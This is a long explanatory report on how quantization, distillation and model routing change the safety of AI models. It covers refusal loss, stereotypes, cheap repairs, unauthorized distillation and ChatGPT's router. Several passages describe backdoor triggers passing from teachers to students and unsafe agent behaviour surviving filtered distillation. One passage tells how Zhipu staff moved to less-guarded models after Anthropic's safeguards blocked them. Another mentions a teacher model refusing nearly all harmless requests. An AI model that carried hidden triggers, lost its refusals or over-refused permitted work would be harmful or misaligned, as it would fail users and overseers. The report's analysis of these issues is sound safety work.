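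Kaya also made a version of Llama with half the usual rounding error. Its ability to predict ordinary text was almost unchanged, but its compliance with disguised harmful requests fell by 5.8 points. A routine quality check would probably have missed the drop. The full 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so the change is not simply a gain in safety.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found that ten of 51 combinations of model and format stayed close to or above their original text quality while their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ versions, and none used 8 bits. The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its main quality score improved. In the earlier decision rule, π, the chance that customers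 notice, is close to zero for a version like this because they would see a slightly better model.

These results conflict with others on the same methods. Refusal fell by 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B, but Kaya found no significant change in an AWQ version of what appears to be the same model. The two studies used different prompts and judges, and their AWQ versions may also have differed. The name of a method alone is therefore a poor predictor of how it will affect a model's refusals.

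*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), a broader comparison, found less to worry about. It tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token), collecting about 322,000 responses. Reducing precision to 4 bits with AWQ left harmful compliance unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, where harmful compliance rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

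Temperature was a larger risk than lower precision. At the highest temperature, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53% among the vulnerable models, even where the average compliance rate barely changed. Lower precision and higher temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Larsen likewise found in *The Instability of Safety* that 18% to 28% of 876 harmful prompts could produce either a refusal or compliance from the same model, depending on temperature and random seed. Researchers who run each prompt only once on each version of a model can easily mistake this variation for an effect of quantization.

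Providers can also quantize only the key-value cache, the data a model keeps about the conversation so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, describe this as a default in commercial serving software. They tested eleven models with 3.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%. Some models began to fail at much higher precision than others, and the researchers found no number of bits that was safe for all of them.

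### Stereotypes in longer answers

Refusal tests cover only requests that a model should turn down. In *QuantiBias*, published in July 2026, Ferrara also examined harmless, open-ended questions that left room for a stereotype. The main experiment tested Qwen3.6-27B in eight languages. The smaller Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet-5, which is from outside the Qwen family, judged the answers.

| Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Full precision | 4-bit | 2-bit | 1-bit |
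| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual bits per weight | 16 | 5.24 | 2.79 | 1.13 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Avoids stereotypes in multiple choice | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| General knowledge | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Stereotypes in open answers (Claude Sonnet-5) | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotypes in open answers (Qwen3-8B) | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

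Scores on the short tests barely changed, even at about one bit per weight, but Sonnet-5 found a stereotype in about a quarter of the open-ended answers. One prompt came from a landlord whose late-paying tenants included students and middle-aged people. If the answer generalizes about either group, it harms the tenants rather than the landlord, who has little reason to complain to the provider.

Ferrara did not run the open-ended test at full precision, so the original model might produce just as many stereotypes. The results show that short tests can miss a serious problem in a quantized model, but not that quantization caused it.

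Ferrara does not establish whether the rate rises with compression, because the two judges disagree. A separate bias benchmark offers better evidence that it does. Sonnet-5 flagged 13.5% of answers at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits, with about 960 answers per version, a difference far beyond sampling error. But the samples for five smaller models were too small to settle the question.

In an August article for a general audience, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) kept this caveat and called the link between more compression and more bias "the less certain claim." But Ferrara also attributed any changes to compression alone and concluded that a model can pass every test and still reach users "measurably more biased." The paper's abstract makes a similar claim. Without results at full precision, neither can show that the compressed model was more biased than the original.

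In the paper, labels exaggerate compression, because most versions keep 11% to 40% more bits than their names suggest. The article also reversed this finding, stating that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Those figures are how many times smaller the models became.

Letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the stereotype rate on Qwen, as measured with the Qwen3-8B judge, but had almost no effect on Google's Gemma-4-31B. A provider that cut both precision and reasoning on a model like Qwen would lose that reduction in stereotyping.

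*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) compared three models at full precision and after quantization. The models answered 12,148 multiple-choice questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. The questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice was always "unknown." Rath and Maliakkal asked each question five times and counted the questions that never drew a stereotyped answer at full precision but drew at least one after quantization.

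| Model | New stereotypes at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Rerunning the original model with new random seeds would also produce a few new stereotyped answers, but the 8-bit results suggest that this noise is below 1%. The count leaves out questions on which a model improved, so the overall share of stereotyped answers is a better measure of the net effect. That share rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits.

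Rath and Maliakkal argue that perplexity does not reveal the new stereotypes that appear at lower precision. In their abstract, they report that perplexity rose by less than 3% for all three models at 4 bits, but their detailed results show rises of 2.8% to 10.5%. For Phi-3.5-mini, the rise in perplexity would have been a clear warning, especially at 3 bits. Their argument is stronger for Mistral-7B, which showed many new stereotypes with a modest rise in perplexity.

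Tests in English may understate the loss of safety. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, measured safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that quantization reduced it more outside English. A provider that tests only in English could therefore approve a version noticeably less safe for its Korean or Arabic users. They also found that dynamic quantization, which adjusts the rounding scale as the model runs, was more stable than static quantization, which fixes the scale in advance.

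### What repairs recover and cost

In *Q-resafe*, Chen and colleagues repair a quantized model by giving it and the original model the same prompts, then training it to prefer the original's answers. To limit side effects, they change only the weights that seem most important for safety.

They tried this on a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat that carried out 42.2% of harmful requests.

| Share of weights the repair may change | Harmful compliance | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
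| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.2% | none |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Changing 60% of the weights restores almost all of the lost safety without lowering the quality score, though compliance with harmful requests stays slightly above the original model's 0.3%. The repair takes about 1.2 GPU-hours, which costs a few dollars on a rented GPU. Even if the cost grew in proportion to size, a model a hundred times larger would need about 120 GPU-hours, or a few hundred dollars, which is trivial for a large provider.

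Chen and colleagues also tested a repair without retraining that keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest. At high temperature, the original Llama complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, the 4-bit AWQ version with 37.1% and the repaired version with 30.6%.

Al Hakim and colleagues' critical weight protection works in a similar way, but also preserves weights that matter for fairness. They report that it reduces the losses in both safety and fairness without retraining. The preserved weights take up extra memory for as long as the model is in use. If a provider kept 5% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, for example, the average would rise from 4 bits to 4.6, and the provider would lose about 5% of the memory saved by lowering the precision.

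Alignment-aware quantization tries to prevent the damage instead of repairing it. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety term to the objective that the software optimizes while compressing the model. The extra computing happens once, before the model serves any customers. Rath and Maliakkal doubt that general safety methods like this fully address bias, which they think needs its own tests and repairs.

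*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* describes a method for the key-value cache that uses 20 prompts to diagnose how a model's refusals fail. In the best case, the method then recovers 97% of the lost alignment without retraining.

### When the saving is harmless

Plain rounding of the weights to 8 bits looks nearly harmless. Kaya found no significant shift in refusals at 8 bits after correcting for multiple tests, and the largest change Kadadekar measured with the main judge was 2.6 points. Rounding to 8 bits saves almost half of the memory. Going from 8 bits to 4 saves about another quarter of the original memory, but with a much greater risk of losing refusals. Some 4-bit versions are as safe as the original, but the provider has to test the exact version it will serve. At 3 bits or below, the smaller models in these studies often became more biased, less capable or both.

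A useful test needs far more than 300 prompts. In the earlier invented example, a rise of one percentage point in harmful compliance was enough to outweigh a saving of $0.002 per request. A provider that tested the two versions on separate prompts would need about 20,000 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise from a starting rate of 15%. Testing both versions on the same prompts would cut this to about 6,000, if the verdict changed on only 8% of them.

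Even so, cost is a weak excuse for skipping the test. Generating 6,000 answers from each of the two versions, at 1,000 tokens per answer, takes 12 million tokens. That would cost $60 at the list price of Anthropic's Haiku or $600 at Fable's, plus the cost of judging the answers. Collecting thousands of varied harmful prompts is harder, but a provider can reuse them for every new version.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large commercial models, because most of the evidence comes from open models with 1 billion to 31 billion weights, compressed with free software. Larger models may tolerate compression better, since Qwen3.6-27B kept refusing harmful requests at one bit per weight while Qwen3-1.7B became incoherent at four. Large providers can also train a model to tolerate low precision and add safety classifiers. But Xu and colleagues studied models with up to 72 billion weights,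 and a more capable model can do more damage when it does comply.

None of these studies compares a closed commercial model with its own quantized version. Providers usually quantize to save money or memory, but the studies contain no evidence that a commercial provider knowingly accepted a loss of safety in return. Customers have little evidence to judge by unless disclosure rules require the provider to state the precision it tested, or outside tests detect that it has substituted a quantized version.

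## Training a small model on a large model's answers

Distillation replaces a model with a smaller student trained on its answers, whereas quantization keeps the same model. A student can cost far less to run than its teacher, but it refuses dangerous requests only if it learned to in training.

### How a student learns

The developer collects a large set of prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek used about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other work, such as writing and role-play. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights.

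The simplest method trains the student to predict each token that the teacher wrote. A richer method trains it to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher would refuse a borderline request 80% of the time. One written answer shows either a refusal or compliance, while the probabilities show the 80–20 split. Training then reduces the divergence

Σ p·log(p/q),

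where p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. A student that is still split 50–50 has a divergence of 0.19, and a perfect match has zero.

To train a small model to match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs access to the teacher's internal numbers. Commercial endpoints don't expose enough of them, as Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, so a competitor has to train on the teacher's written answers.

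Training a student is cheap because its teacher has already gone through the expensive trial-and-error training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps on 512 of its own answers per step. That is about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The students learned from 800,000 finished answers and generated none. DeepSeek also concluded that trial-and-error training of a 32-billion-weight model might not even match distillation.

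Running a student is cheaper mainly because it needs less memory. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits, while the 32-billion-weight student needs 64 gigabytes at 16 bits. R1 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so a student has to be quite small to save much computation as well.

### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers choose prompts for the skills they want the student to have, and the large model's answers to math and coding problems contain almost no refusals. They then tend to test the student on the same skills. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these tests don't check whether safety behavior has carried over.

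The order of R1's training made this worse. DeepSeek trained a separate model on 106,000 labeled prompts to score answers as safe or unsafe, but used those scores only at the end of R1's last training stage. It appears to have collected the 800,000 examples before that stage, so they would not reflect what R1 learned during it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety training for the students themselves.

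*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested how well a rare behavior transfers from teacher models to student models. The teachers refused almost every time a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers learned little of this behavior, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities learned substantially more. Broad traits, such as knowledge of a benchmark, transferred with both methods. An artificial trigger differs from a harmful request, but both call for behavior that is rare in ordinary training data.

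### DeepSeek-R1's students

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares R1's 70-billion-weight student with R1 and with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek made the student from. The student and Llama are the same size, so size cannot explain a difference between them. The table shows the paper's safety rates converted to harmful-compliance rates, with 95% sampling error.

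| Harmful compliance (%) | Llama 3.3 | Student | R1 (teacher) | Student minus Llama (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 47.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 | +6.9 ± 1.8 |
| Cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 92.6 | +4.8 ± 6.1 |
| Abuse of a code interpreter | 29.6 | 56.8 | 50.4 | +27.2 ± 5.9 |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | +4.0 ± 2.7 |

The student complied more often than Llama on every test, though the difference on cyberattacks could be due to chance. It complied more often than R1 on two tests and less often on one. On a five-point scale of phishing ability, the student scored 1.96, compared with 2.89 for R1 and 1.61 for Llama.

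R1 had little safety to pass on to smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this reasoning training. But a cheap model doesn't have to be compliant. OpenAI's o3-mini carried out 29.9% of the requests in the policy test and complied in 5% of the phishing conversations.

Chinese-language tests are more favorable to the students. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six with ordinary versions of the same Qwen and Llama models. One task measured how accurately a model identified risky content in multiple-choice questions. Another posed risky questions and counted harmful answers.

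| Model | Accuracy, ordinary version (%) | Accuracy, R1 student (%) | Harmful answers, ordinary version (%) | Harmful answers, R1 student (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.50 | 54.44 | 15.77 | 7.13 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.01 | 66.50 | 7.13 | 3.02 |
| Llama 8B | 69.18 | 76.45 | 3.67 | 3.02 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.64 | 81.88 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.68 | 82.13 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 87.43 | 82.58 | 6.91 | 3.46 |

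Zhang and colleagues emphasize the drop in accuracy, which affected four of the six distilled models and was worst on questions about discrimination. But four of the six gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinary versions, and the other two gave only a handful (the percentages fit a test of 463 questions, so 1.30% is six answers). Size mattered at least as much as distillation: among the distilled Qwen models, the share of harmful answers fell from 7.13% for the smallest to 0.86% for the largest.

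The ordinary versions had already been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the starting points of the 7B and 8B students as raw models without that training. Those two students had few refusals to lose in distillation, so comparing them with the ordinary versions also doesn't quite show what distillation changed. The 70B student is a cleaner test, since DeepSeek started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to refuse.

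### Distillation compared with ordinary fine-tuning

As with the retrained quantized models, further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even without a teacher, so isolating the teacher's effect requires a control group trained on the same data without one. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) include this control in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They trained three small models that already refused harmful requests on about 15,000 harmless instructions. One version of each model learned only from the reference answers, and another was also trained to match the output probabilities of a larger model from the same family.

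| Harmful compliance (%) | Before | Fine-tuned without a teacher | Distilled | Distilled without chat markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.18 | 22.50 | 39.75 | 29.81 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 28.71 | 30.86 | 27.36 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.56 | 13.25 | 19.56 | 14.25 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 53.18 | 51.36 | 19.18 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.69 | 31.94 | 30.81 | 17.81 |
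| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 41.67 | 40.99 | 34.93 |

Distillation raised harmful compliance in all six comparisons, but fine-tuning without a teacher raised it nearly as much in four of them. The teacher made a large additional difference, of 17 points, only for Llama on HarmBench. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from retraining on data without refusals. Two other benchmarks in the study are harder to use because some of their figures for fine-tuning without a teacher seem to be fractions in a table of percentages.

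The last column shows a cheap way to limit the damage. Chat models normally receive text with markers showing where each user or model turn begins. Leaving these markers out during training preserved most of the refusals in Gemma and Qwen, though the students also improved less at ordinary tasks. Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to markers in the student's input, but their own results don't fully support this. Harmful compliance rose by less than three points when only the student or only the teacher received the markers, and Gemma's 35-point jump on SORRY-Bench appeared only when both did.

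A customer probably wouldn't notice that distillation had made Llama less safe. Its score for matching reference answers to ordinary instructions rose from 19.84 to 29.03, so the distilled model would have looked like an improvement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that are never mentioned in its training data. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. They told a teacher that it was obsessed with an animal, had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982", and trained a student on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that a student whose teacher loved cats sometimes named cats as its favorite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model.

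Cloud and colleagues found that the trait generally failed to pass when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher then changes by a small amount d. For any input, let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jd. A training step that narrows this gap moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

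d·(JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

It is never negative, so the student tends to move toward the teacher whatever the input is about, but this is not guaranteed if the two models have different starting weights.

This condition excludes much of the distillation that providers do to save money. A student with fewer weights than its teacher cannot start from the same weights, unless the developer makes it by cutting parts out of the teacher. R1's students came from Qwen and Llama, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for their behavior. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect also depends on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

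The effect may still matter for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on the work of unsafe agents after filtering out the unsafe actions. The students were as capable as before, but their unsafe behavior rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and by 20.0 points over a control in another. The results varied widely between training runs.

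### Teaching a student to refuse

Zhang and colleagues made R1 and its six student models safer by training them on about 50,000 additional examples, a mix of safety instructions and reasoning problems. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18.39 percentage points and harmful answers fell by 1.45 points, with no significant loss in reasoning ability.

The computing cost is small. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the examples average 2,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-weight model on them once would take about 30 hours on a single modern chip, or less than $100 at typical rental prices. Writing and checking the examples probably costs much more, but a developer can reuse them for every student model.

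Training on a safe teacher's answers can make a student model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), this happened to students trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though only 3.1% of attempts to get around o1-mini's refusals succeeded. The paper suggests that the students magnified the teacher's rare failures, though ordinary forgetting during fine-tuning could also explain the result.

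*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that even when R1's final answer was safe, its reasoning often failed to recognize that the request was harmful, or included dangerous details, such as the components of a poison, before refusing. A student model trained on this text also learns those details, so developers need to filter the reasoning as well as the final answer.

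The choice of teacher also matters. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), R1's 7B student initially complied with 79.75% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Safety training data from larger models reduced this rate far more than data the student wrote itself. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student became safer without copying these excessive refusals.

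### When a laboratory distills its own model

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. A laboratory that does this owns both models, so it can run the same safety tests on them. Customers usually know that they are buying a smaller model, because it has its own name and price, but not whether it refuses harmful requests as reliably as the larger one. When a provider's software chooses the model, customers may not even know that they are getting the smaller one.

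Distillation can save so much that a provider could profit despite a fairly large loss of safety. In the earlier invented example, each percentage point of additional harmful compliance caused $0.005 of expected harm per request. If a small model saves roughly the price gap between Anthropic's Opus and Haiku models, two cents for a 1,000-token answer, society would lose from the switch if harmful compliance rose by more than 4 points. A provider that bore a tenth of the harm, and lost no customers over it, would still profit until the rise reached 40 points. The example probably overstates the harm, because a weaker model's answers are less useful to a criminal.

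People who rely on a bad answer bear the losses, as do strangers whom a user harms with the model's help. Saving money explains why a company would distill a model, but the repair costs so little that it hardly explains leaving the student unsafe. DeepSeek said it released R1's students to give people access to powerful AI at a lower energy cost. It gave the weights away, so whoever runs the students gets the saving.

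### Unauthorized copies

A competitor can also train its model on the answers of another company's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said models built this way were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. OpenAI made a similar argument to Congress, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. In an April memo, the White House said distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols, according to ASIS International.

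By September, Anthropic had dropped the qualification, stating in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its safeguards "do not transfer" to unauthorized copies. The company attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also cited its own research finding that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even from exchanges that barely touch on those subjects. It published no figures for this finding or for the loss of safeguards.

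The claim is partly true by definition, because safety classifiers and account checks are separate from the model and nobody can copy them by training on its answers. Evidence from models trained on R1's answers suggests that coding and reasoning answers would also teach a model few refusals. But the company making the copy can add its own safety training, as DeepSeek did for R1. To show that copying makes a model less safe, researchers would have to train the same starting model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results.

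Anthropic gives more detailed evidence about who did the copying. It says matching payment methods, internet addresses and request data led to particular researchers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that.

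The accusers also have a commercial interest. Chinese developers sell tokens for much less than Anthropic does, and Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter about Alibaba, asked American lawmakers to penalize offending laboratories and called the copying a subsidy for geopolitical competitors.

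Sokhansanj argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that distillation is not theft, although using false accounts may be illegal. He wants the government to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or strips them away before it imposes strong restrictions. Lambert considers Anthropic's concern fair but doubts that copying was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. He notes that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also calls the effect oversold and describes the practice as little different from what Western laboratories do. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

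None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the White House policy as an attempt to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

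The lab whose model was copied loses sales to a cheaper rival, so it has a strong reason to fight copying whether or not the copies are dangerous. Users can lose their privacy. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own customers' conversations into Claude to produce training data, and that the conversations included names, email addresses and company secrets. If the copy helps someone commit a crime, the victim is usually a stranger to both companies. A copier that publishes the weights can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use, and it probably bears almost none of the harm.

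Anthropic says that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged less well guarded.

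## ChatGPT's model router and cheaper fallback models

A provider with a large model and a cheaper small one can let customers choose which model answers each request, or use a router to choose. OpenAI has tried both in ChatGPT since August 2025. Most users don't know that ChatGPT offers models with different abilities, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* points out, so the default matters a great deal.

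### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models with a router that chose among them. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, lists a fast main model, a slower "thinking" model that reasons before it answers, and mini versions of both. Many users complained that they had lost control, and some suspected OpenAI of passing off weaker models as better ones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), on August 12 the company let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, and gave paying users back an older favorite, GPT-4o. Plus subscribers could send 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking before a mini version took over.

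In September, OpenAI began using routing for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle such topics with more care. ChatGPT made this choice separately for each message and named the active model only when a user asked. Turley was responding to "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users, so some of them had noticed the switch and disliked it, although OpenAI meant it to protect them.

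On October 3, OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to recognize and respond better to distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the updated model with the August version on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The company concluded that Instant now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking and began sending these conversations to Instant instead.

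On December 11, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. They got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. The Decoder and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* both reported that the change ended the routing of distressed users to reasoning models, but by OpenAI's chronology, this routing had mostly ended in October. In December, free users lost automatic reasoning on other difficult questions.

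In August 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free and Go users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) described the change as an expansion of access, since these users also got unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions. The button gives Luna more time to reason but doesn't call Sol, the larger model that paying users get.

GPT-6 Luna began to replace GPT-5.6 Luna for free and Go users on October 8, and the release notes list no further change to the default up to October 30. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) also names GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page revised in late October, still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default, so a user who looked up the model could have found two different answers.

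### How a router weighs quality against cost

Suppose an expensive model answers a given request well with probability q₂, and a cheap model with probability q₁. If a good answer is worth v, and the models cost c₂ and c₁ per answer, the router should use the expensive one when

v·(q₂ − q₁) > c₂ − c₁.

Both models can name the capital of France, so the left side is zero and the cheap model is the right choice. Routing this way saves money at little loss if a good answer is worth about the same on every request, but it can go badly wrong if a few requests matter far more than the rest.

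OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. With the billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in August 2026, that would be 1.5 million people. The example below borrows this share and assumes that 15 of 10,000 requests come from people in distress. The other numbers are invented:

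- An answer costs 0.2 cents from the cheap model and 2 cents from the expensive one.
- The cheap model answers 92% of ordinary requests well, but only 60% of those from people in distress.
- The expensive model answers 98% of the distressed requests well.
- A bad answer to a person in distress does $20 of harm on average (most do none, and a few do a great deal).

| Model that gets the 15 distressed requests | Good answers among all 10,000 | Cost of answering | Expected harm |
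| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expensive | 92.01% | $20.27 | $6 |
| Cheap | 91.95% | $20.00 | $120 |

Sending all 15 to the cheap model saves 27 cents and adds $114 of harm. Average quality falls by 0.06 percentage points, which a provider would probably attribute to chance.

A router can reach this result in two ways. If its developers tuned it on average quality, it may value every good answer at, say, 4 cents. The expensive model's advantage of 38 points is then worth 1.5 cents, less than its additional cost of 1.8 cents, so the router picks the cheap model even when it recognizes the distress. A router with the right values may also fail to recognize the distress. If p is the chance that a message comes from a person in distress, the expensive model is worth using when

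p·0.38·$20 > $0.018,

or when p exceeds about 0.24%. The router should call the expensive model even if it is 99.7% sure that the user is fine.

Improving the cheap model makes both mistakes less serious. If it answered 97% of distressed requests well, missing all 15 would add only $3 of harm, and the threshold for p would rise to 9%. OpenAI's October 2025 update took this approach.

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies model routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router can be as difficult as building Amazon's recommendation system, a task that takes many experts years. He also suspected, but could not confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined answers that contradicted each other. OpenAI's safety tables list scores for each model separately, so they don't measure a router's mistakes. A benchmark for routers would need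 to send messages of known risk and count how many reach the intended model.

### Why free users lost automatic reasoning

Shortly after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Few free users had chosen reasoning models themselves before the router, so most were unlikely to select one from a menu if it were removed.

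The increase was expensive. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a fast one, and Altman's percentages are shares of messages, the average cost of an answer for free users would have risen by about half, from 1.09 to 1.63 times the cost of a fast answer. These users paid no subscription, and OpenAI didn't start testing ads in ChatGPT until February 2026. Gizmodo interpreted the rollback as a cost-saving measure and suggested that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to check which model they had.

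The Decoder, citing WIRED, gives another explanation. Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, and a person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

The release notes gave the official reason as "to maximize choice". This is the weakest explanation, because OpenAI could have offered more choice by keeping automatic switching as an option. Cost and waiting time are both plausible reasons, and both could apply, since dropping the router saved money and made answers faster. On the same assumptions as above, the router nearly doubled the average cost of serving Plus subscribers, but OpenAI kept it for them. This is consistent with OpenAI cutting costs where it earns least, but paying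 users may also be more willing to wait for a better answer. The public evidence doesn't separate the two motives.

### Safety scores in the same release

OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares the expensive Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheap Luna. A second card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers new versions of Sol and Luna that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in August.

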